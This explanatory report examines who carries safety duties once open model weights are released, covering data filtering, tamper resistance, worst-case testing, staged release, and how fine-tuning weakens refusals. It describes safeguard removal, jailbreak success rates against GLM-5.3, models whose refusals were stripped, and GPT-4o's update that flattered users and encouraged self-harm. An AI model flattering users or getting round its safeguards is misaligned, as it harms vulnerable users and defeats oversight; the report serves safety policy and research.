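# Who carries safety responsibility once AI model weights are openly released

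## What happens to control over a model when its weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia all publish such models. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch how people use the model and can switch it off. Developers of open-weight models lose this control over downloaded copies, which users can alter, pass on or run in private.

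Someone still has to carry out three safety duties after a model's weights are released. Safety tuning trains the model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. Abuse response means receiving and judging reports of misuse, then removing, restricting or referring what is found. Incident reporting means telling an authority, a developer or a public database that a model caused harm or nearly did. One company can carry out all three for a closed model, but for an open-weight model they fall to several parties, many of whom have never been in contact. Federated social networks such as Mastodon, in which thousands of independently run servers exchange posts, face a comparable problem with moderation.

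### Weights, fine-tuning, compression and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse a request, but nobody can tell what it has learned simply by reading them.

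Running a finished model is called inference. The computer uses the weights to calculate the next fragment of a word from the user's text, adds it to the text and repeats. This requires memory and processing power, but not the training data, the developer's permission or, on a private machine, an internet connection.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. It costs a small fraction of the original training. Some fine-tuners leave the original file alone and publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of it. Others merge two or more models into one. The non-profit Partnership on AI pointed out in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. The result depends on what the fine-tuner intends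 and how well the work goes.

Compression, usually by quantization, stores each weight with less precision. Quantizing a model with 70 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from about 140 gigabytes to 35, which a well-equipped home computer can hold. The rounding changes the model's answers somewhat, though often too little for users to mind.

### A service and a file

When the developer alone serves a model, every request comes from an account and passes through a filter before reaching the model, and the answer passes through another filter. The developer can log the whole exchange. If something goes wrong, it can suspend the account, tighten a filter or replace the model for all customers overnight. Closed models can still be misused. Customers can coax harmful answers out of them, and some developers let customers fine-tune them through the service. But the developer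 keeps what Partnership on AI calls "more direct levers to monitor and moderate usage".

Release removes most of the developer's controls, because only the weights are distributed. Safety tuning remains in the weights until somebody changes it, but a copy runs without the developer's filters, accounts and logs unless the person running it builds new ones. The developer can publish a corrected version, but saved copies of the old one still work. Partnership on AI concluded that original developers will in effect be unable to decommission what others build on released weights, which is one reason to test a model thoroughly before release.

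Developers also don't usually share everything they know about a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and found that none included the data recipe required by the definition. Downstream users can therefore change a model without being told what its developer put into the training data or filtered out of it.

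### Who can see, change and stop what

If responsibility is to follow control, the first step is to identify who has control, and six parties matter here. The *original developer* trained the model and first released its weights. A *fine-tuner* changes a released model by further training, merging or editing. The result is a *derivative model*, a term that also covers compressed copies. A *model hub*, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, is a site where people download weights. An *inference host* runs a model on its own machines for customers. An *application builder* puts a model inside a product, such as a tutoring app or a customer service chatbot. The *end user* is the person or organisation that uses the model, either on its own machines or through someone else's service.

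| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own tests, public download totals, and whatever people report to it | The weights before release, and later versions | Its own service and future releases, but no copy that somebody has already saved |
| Fine-tuner | Its own training data and tests, and the parent model's documentation | The behaviour of its derivative, including safeguards inside the weights | Downloads from its own page |
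| Model hub | Uploaded files and their descriptions, uploaders' accounts, download totals | Its rules, warnings and search rankings | Downloads from its own site, and uploaders' accounts |
| Inference host | Requests and answers on its machines, and customers' accounts | The filters around the model, and which version it runs | A request, a customer, or a model on its service |
| Application builder | What users type into the product and what comes back | Instructions to the model, filters, and the choice of model | A user or a feature of the product |
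| End user at home | Everything on the machine | Everything on the machine, weights included | Their own use |

The entries describe powers that many parties don't use. An inference host may choose to keep no logs, or may promise its customers not to look. The roles also overlap, since a single company can train a model, publish it, and sell access to it as a host. That company can see much of how the model is used on its own service, but not how it is used elsewhere. An end user who goes through a host has much less power than the last row suggests, because the host's filters and rules apply.

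The widest difference is between the hub and the inference host, although both are commonly said to "host" models. A hub distributes files, so it can see that someone requested a model but not what happens afterward. Its sanctions work mainly through logins and therefore, as Partnership on AI observed, reach people who upload models better than people who download them. An inference host is in a position closer to that of a closed developer because it handles users' conversations with the model. The original developer and outside researchers have only totals to work with. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open model adoption, uses Hugging Face's public figures for downloads and derivatives as its primary data.

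An early attempt to divide the work on this basis came from a workshop that Partnership on AI held with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. Participants sorted fifteen measures into prevention, detection and response, and assigned each to one or more of four groups: model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. One example was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Providers can screen such material out of the training data, and both providers and adapters can add content filters. Hosting services can act against models built to make these images, application developers can add detection and a way for users to complain, and social media platforms can slow the spread of any that get through.

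The workshop's answers on the three duties were uneven. It made providers responsible for durable safeguards inside the model, with adapters in a supporting role, and made hosting services and application developers responsible for enforcing usage rules. It assigned incident reporting to every group on the map, with providers, hosting services and application developers as main actors and adapters as secondary ones. Such a broad assignment is weak, and Partnership on AI itself warned that responsibility can be overlooked in so complex a chain. The map also had no column for end users, although a person running a model at home is the only one who sees what it does there. The map remains a useful record of what experts thought each group could do in 2024, but it is not evidence that any group did it.

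### A chain from A to F

In a hypothetical case, developer A trains a model with 70 billion parameters, tunes it to refuse harmful requests and releases the weights. B, a small company, fine-tunes it to answer medical questions. C, a hobbyist, compresses B's version to a quarter of its size. Hub D distributes C's file. Inference host E downloads the file from D and serves the model to paying customers. F downloads the same file and runs the model at home.

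Suppose one of E's customers asks about a drug and gets a dangerous answer. E may have a record of the exchange and can add a filter the same afternoon, but it cannot tell from the record whether the fault came from A's training, B's fine-tuning or C's rounding. To find out, someone would have to ask all three versions the same question. A learns of the problem only if E or the customer reports it.

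Now F gets the same answer at home. No record of it exists outside F's machine. D knows at most that somebody requested a file some weeks ago, and A, B, C and E know nothing. If F wants to complain, it is far from obvious who to complain to, because the page where F downloaded the file carries the name of C, who has never trained a model.

Suppose, finally, that A traces the fault to its own training and publishes a corrected version. For the correction to reach F, B has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, C has to compress the result, D has to list it, and F has to notice the new version and download another 35 gigabytes. E also has to replace its copy. If B has lost interest, the correction goes no further than A's page.

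### How many models there are, and how they descend from one another

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) had reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users. A Chinese news article on the company's summer survey, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A hub could therefore cover nearly all downloads by examining only its most popular few per cent of models. That is encouraging for abuse response, although downloads don't measure use, and a single copy can do a good deal of harm in the wrong hands.

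These models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Hugging Face published its autumn survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. It gives a range of two to five months, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

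Results on individual tests vary a good deal around the average. On one software engineering test, two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, solved 69% of the tasks, and the leading model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the other open models stayed below 10%. For many ordinary purposes, though, capabilities that only a closed developer could offer in the summer can be downloaded by the winter, without the developer's filters and logs.

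Derivatives make up a large share of the total. People have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, 凤凰网 reported. Derivatives are also often made in a different country from the original. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones. A and B in the invented chain might therefore easily answer to different governments.

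To trace how such families grow, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, linked 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to the parents their uploaders had named. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, a family of 147 models. IBM made the first, and eighteen models descend directly from it, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, but the family still spans five generations.

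That shape is typical in some respects. Many families are broad and shallow, with many derivatives of one popular original. Across the whole collection, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child but only 40,922 pairs of grandparent and grandchild. Compressed copies seldom have derivatives of their own, so C's place at the end of the invented chain is realistic. Some lines, however, go back nearly forty generations.

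A compressed copy can also be downloaded far more often than the original. On Hugging Face's list in late October, DeepSeek's own upload of one new model had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version by an outside research group had 1.38 million. The ratio is rough because the counter tracks file requests rather than individual users, but it suggests that many users never visit the original developer's page or see any warning on it. Four of the top thirty models on that list had names advertising that someone had removed the model's refusals.

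Information also gets lost when people build new models from released ones. The main documentation for a model is its model card, a page on its uses, limits and risks. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models. Where a parent model and its derivative both had one, the parent's was on average about twice as long, and roughly 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of the pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, more often than not a looser one. These figures depend on what uploaders chose to record, so a copy whose uploader left out the parent appears in the data as an original.

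## What can the original developer still do about safety?

The original developer has most of its influence before release, when it alone decides what data to train the model on, how the model should respond to harmful requests, which tests it must pass and who can try it first. After release, the developer can issue warnings, release fixes and take reports of problems, but it can't make anyone heed the warnings or adopt the fixes. Its safety measures differ in cost, and even more in how effective they remain once other people have the weights.

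### Filtering the training data

Before training, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text. A fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, but to add knowledge the model never had, they must collect the material and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter. A simple program searched each document for terms common in texts about biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, a model that sorts texts, then judged the rest. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

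The team measured the effect with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder format, which kept models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what protections added after training had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the rival protection but made no difference to the filtered models.

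This defence has two large gaps. First, the filtered models performed well when the researchers gave them a document containing the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could presumably do the same. The team pointed out, however, that a person who can find the right document may not need much help from a model. Second, anyone equipped to train a model for a hundred steps would not find 10,000 much harder. O'Brien and colleagues thought good training material would be harder to get, since the research datasets that include their biology texts had cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, had no training in conversation, and were tested on answering questions rather than planning laboratory work.

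OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company reused a filter from an earlier model to roughly halve the text from several biology-related datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

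These findings are compatible because half of a large body of biology text is still a lot to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* team tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, likewise suspected that results depend on how developers build the filter. They found this hard to check because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed.

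Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has not worked reliably for toxic language or for a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, and in some experiments the filtered models were easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even so, the *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

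### Safety tuning and resistance to tampering

A developer cannot filter out every harmful use, so it also relies on safety tuning. This requires no extra work from anyone downstream, but it is easily undone. OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities, and further training can weaken refusals even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it.

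Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive later changes to the model. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. Other methods simulate tampering during training and teach the model to withstand it. Researchers who develop these methods often report that they resist further training on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test them, the best methods last for several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, which makes them hard for developers to adopt when users choose models on quality.

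In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous documents supplied to them, which filtering could not do. The two together resisted several attacks better than either did alone, but no defence held against an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

### Testing the model in its worst state

Developers commonly test how often a model refuses harmful requests. For an open-weight model, these tests cover the unmodified version, which a determined attacker is least likely to use. OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might before releasing it.

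Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. They removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model, then made it as capable as they could in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the tests. The first was whether an adversary could bring the model up to "High" capability, which the company's risk policy defines in biology as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models in general could do in biology.

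In biology, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. In emulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints, and the researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model stayed below High in both fields, and the company went ahead with the release.

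The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the rival open models got no comparable extra training. But it may understate the danger, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and small sets of specialist data, and people with better tools can return to the same weights years later. The researchers also acknowledged that when each release is measured against existing models, every release in a series can look like a small step and the series can still end with a dangerous model.

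OpenAI also set the threshold and made the release decision. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected to the lack of outside oversight. Their objection seems fair, although OpenAI did publish enough for outsiders to challenge its reasoning. Unlike filtering, a test adds no protection to the weights, so its only value is the chance that the developer will postpone or cancel a release because of the result.

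### Staged access and the case of GLM-5.3

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few vetted partners, then to customers of its own service and finally as downloadable weights. At each stage it can look for unexpected uses and still change its plans. This delays the full release, and the developer may lose customers to a faster rival. Access restrictions no longer work once the weights are out, but any security flaws the partners have found and repaired remain fixed.

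Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, began a staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The weights were public by early September, about three weeks after the announcement.

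Later that month Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier because of its hacking abilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarised the figures. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.3's predecessor zero. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of personal attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

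GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent such uses. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. The contrast with Claude is partly because a closed developer can put filters around its model and keep them there. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with building exploits, and Z.ai had that warning before it published the new weights.

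Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, and some observers thought the alarm was overdone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited a joint US and British test in July in which Kimi K3, another open model, failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is little evidence about GLM-5.3, which did much better on the same benchmark. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, gave a stronger reply. According to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, he observed that by 6 October, more than a month after release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is real evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker than it sounds because the developer has no logs from private copies and victims seldom learn which model an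 attacker used.

Defenders may get more time from the lag between closed and open models than from staged release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February. That is a lag of four months, compared with roughly three weeks from the staged release of GLM-5.3.

Developers could also keep some of a model's layers on their own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues regard these as possible intermediate steps between closed and open release. None of them amounts to open release, because users can't run the full model independently. Existing encryption methods also work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

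### Documentation, filters and later versions

A developer can publish its test results, the model's known weaknesses and advice on safe use along with the weights. This takes mainly staff time, and it helps fine-tuners and hosts who want to behave responsibly. The information may not reach people further downstream, because derivatives often have less detailed model cards than the models they were built from.

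A companion filter, or guard model, is a separate downloadable model that screens requests and answers. Released examples include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. Whoever runs the main model pays for the extra computing and can leave the filter off. But a ready-made filter may be the only protection available to a small company without a safety team. An inference host can also keep the filter running where customers cannot remove it.

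Once a model's weights are released, the developer depends on other people's cooperation to fix safety problems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss had a similar problem, OpenAI could only publish a warning and a better version, which would require another round of training and testing.

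To find out that something is wrong, the developer needs a contact point that people know about and staff who read the messages. It can also study misuse on its own hosted service and inspect derivatives that others post publicly. Outside researchers are an obvious source of reports, but some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against people who test safeguards in good faith, and some even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Such a promise would cost them little. (Duties to notify authorities are a separate matter.)

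Before release, developers can put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies the model and its descendants. Compression, merging and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable, so they are most useful for identifying copies that nobody has tried to disguise.

### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety. IBM devoted a section to it, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft a paragraph each, and Google and Alibaba no more than three sentences. DeepSeek, Z.ai, LG and the team behind Llada-8B did not mention it. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered versions of its model. None of the ten reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies.

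A developer may have taken precautions that it didn't report, and the survey did not assess the quality of what developers described. But a downstream company can't rely on precautions it doesn't know about.

Chinese developers disclosed less on average, but the division isn't purely national. Among image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, only FLUX, from Germany's Black Forest Labs, and Alibaba's Wan had any mention of selecting data with safety in mind. Stability AI's reports had none. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that Meta had released its most advanced open models of the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that France's Mistral offered a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without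 comparable evaluations. As long as the standard is voluntary, the most careful developer takes on work and expense that its competitors can skip.

Z.ai has since written a standard with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The standard, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), asks developers to filter hazardous training data and to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. It also calls for developers to test the model under deliberate tampering before release, give auditors full access to the weights, and test again whenever the data, training methods or release plans change materially. Under the standard, models closer to the frontier need more testing, and open-weight models should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than closed ones.

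The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone it may publish the weights, provided that the risk remains broadly acceptable even for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm. In the yellow zone it restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Moving from yellow to green is difficult because vetting partners for a few weeks does not by itself make a stripped copy safer. The developer would need some other reason to publish the weights, such as repairs that defenders have completed in the meantime. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, but Anthropic's results cast doubt on that example, at least on how durable the safeguards are.

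### Which problems remain unsolved?

Even a developer willing to follow every recommendation would run into gaps in the science. Casper and colleagues listed sixteen open problems:

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; how dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data |
| Tamper resistance | How to remove knowledge durably; how to implant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it retrieves |
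| Worst-case testing | How to build common benchmarks; which kinds of alteration to test; how to find the most informative attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether attackers can reconstruct withheld parts of a model; how to make split models fast and cheap enough; whether hardware locks or encryption can be practical |
| Tracing | How to make watermarks survive alteration; how to work out a model's ancestry at scale; how to prove cheaply how a developer trained a model |

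The problems in worst-case testing matter most for dividing responsibility. Requiring developers to test altered versions of their models achieves little until someone can specify which alterations count and how much effort is enough. Otherwise, a developer can meet the requirement with a weak attack and report that its safeguards held.

### Is safety tuning wasted effort?

Critics of upstream safety tuning can point to most of the evidence above. If removing the safeguards from one of the most capable open models costs $1,200, the expense will hardly deter the people most likely to do serious harm. They don't each have to pay it either, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for others to download. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. On this view, refusals mainly inconvenience honest users, including security staff who need help with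 legitimate work.

Defenders of safeguards usually argue that they make misuse harder. This argument is weaker for models protected only by safety tuning, because people share copies with the tuning removed. It is stronger for the largest models, which need expensive hardware to alter and even to run, and for models trained on filtered data, where an attacker has to obtain specialist material as well as computing power. Even then, a single successful attacker could publish the altered model.

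Safety tuning still helps people who aren't trying to misuse a model, most of whom will never look for an uncensored version. A pupil using a tutoring app, or someone in distress typing to a chatbot at night, gets whatever behaviour the original and downstream developers left in the model. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for companion filters, which anyone with the weights can disable but which still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors. Protecting ordinary users is reason enough to do safety tuning, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without that tuning.

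## What happens to safeguards when others modify the model?

Safety tuning benefits ordinary users only if it survives the changes others make before the model reaches those users. Fine-tuning a model on something harmless can accidentally weaken its refusals. Some people deliberately remove the safeguards and share the result. Fine-tuning can also add a harmful ability that the original model never had. Testing and better documentation can reduce accidents, but they won't stop someone who wants an unsafe model.

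### Harmless training, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful answers afterward, even though the data were innocuous. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, so fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in closed models too.

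In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the same two datasets with any questions about safety removed. They saved 150 versions at various stages of training and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Training on the datasets' original answers substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled in every case. The share rose much less when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Unfamiliar material therefore seems to be the main cause of the increase, rather than the fine-tuning process itself.

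In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight larger chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The table covers the 120 versions made with adapters, fifteen for each model.

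| Model | Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | Versions with a rise of 10 points or more | Harmful requests answered by those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
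| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |

General instruction data weakened refusals the most. School maths problems and medical exam questions left them nearly unchanged, except that the maths raised harmful answers in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B on the same maths problems made it substantially less safe, although the model's refusals had stayed intact in Cao's experiments. Fine-tuners therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe because it caused no trouble elsewhere.

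The fine-tuned models still carried information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the original models' internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the classifier worked almost perfectly on all 138 models, including the one that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the activity for harmful requests had become more like the activity for harmless ones. Repairing a model may therefore not require teaching it again what is harmful, although the model may not use the information that researchers can detect in it.

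*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested eleven published derivatives of a small Llama and a small Qwen model. Eight resisted harmful requests less well than the original, and three resisted them better. The largest loss, 14 points, was in a model fine-tuned on a content-safety dataset. A Qwen derivative built for working with software tools gained 18 points, but it also refused far more harmless requests. The paper used a hand-picked sample that included one model with its refusals deliberately removed, so the eight-to-three split is not an estimate for all derivatives. In this sample, the purpose stated on a model's page was a poor guide to its safety.

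Company B in the invented chain fine-tuned A's model for medical questions. *SafeTune* (2026) did something similar with a real model, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions barely changed, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87% to 57.5%. It began to answer questions about making illegal drugs.

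Medical fine-tuning can also damage clinical safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on all six safety measures, including handling of contradictions and fairness between demographic groups. But this outcome is avoidable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

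Training a model to reason at length may also weaken its safeguards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two small reasoning models gave unsafe answers more than half the time, compared with at most 22% for ordinary Llama and Qwen models. This suggests that the training had an effect but doesn't establish it, because the paper compared different models rather than the same models before and after training.

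The degree of compression matters. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) in which models stored at 2 bits per weight were more vulnerable than those stored at 4 or 8. Hobbyist C's 4-bit copy is less compressed than the 2-bit models, but it is still a changed model that nobody has tested.

### Adding abilities the original lacked

A model can become more dangerous even if its refusals stay the same. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues on improvements made after a model's original training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of these improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The original developer cannot test in advance for everything others might add.

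*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) describes GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber fine-tuned on posts from an online forum and uploaded to Hugging Face. It may have been meant as an experiment, but anyone could download it and use it for harassment. Other fine-tuners have adapted image models to make more realistic deepfakes. Yet Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm caused by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They suggested this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because reporters rarely look into whether someone had modified the model.

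### What fine-tuners think they owe

Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and publish image models independently. Seventeen of them, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist, also had full-time jobs. All 19 recognised that models producing child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people can lead to further harm. Twelve wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm and thought creators shared responsibility for keeping the platforms safe.

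The other seven objected to strict rules, mainly because they didn't feel able to vouch for their own models. They were unsure how to divide blame for harm among themselves, the makers of the models they had built on and the people who used their own models. One accepted responsibility for creating a model safely but not for what happened after release, saying "I can't control how every user plays it". Another had come across pornographic images that someone had made with his model, and he did not approve of them.

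As precautions, some creators removed obviously illegal images from their training data, tested the finished model with forbidden words, and checked the models they planned to build on. One creator began testing every model before using it after finding harmful ones while merging other people's work. This is sensible, since a merged model can inherit problems from any of the models it combines. But the tests were improvised, and one participant said people tend to dismiss such work as time-consuming and optional.

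Most participants relied on online communities for advice, and these groups cared more about plagiarism than about harm to outsiders. A member who passed off someone else's model as their own could be expelled, but the groups strictly enforced bans on harmful models only when a member was affected. Documentation reflected the same priorities. Creators usually explained how to use the model and whom to credit, but said little about how they had trained it.

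The sample is small and limited to image models. The interviews may also make creators as a group look more responsible than they are, because people who volunteer for them are probably more conscientious than average, and the researchers noticed in trial interviews that participants tended to give socially acceptable answers.

Few language model derivatives come with any safety information. In January 2026 Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models, picked out the model cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model read them. It found a description of the training data for 362 derivatives and a safety aim or measure for 147, about 5% of the total. Language models make mistakes in reading cards, and the figure of 147 may be too high because it could include cards that announce the removal of refusals.

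The most popular models are more likely to have safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-related fields in the documentation of 376 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. These fields often gave only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how it had been tested or when its safeguards failed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and likewise found that many mentioned safety tests but few described them in depth.

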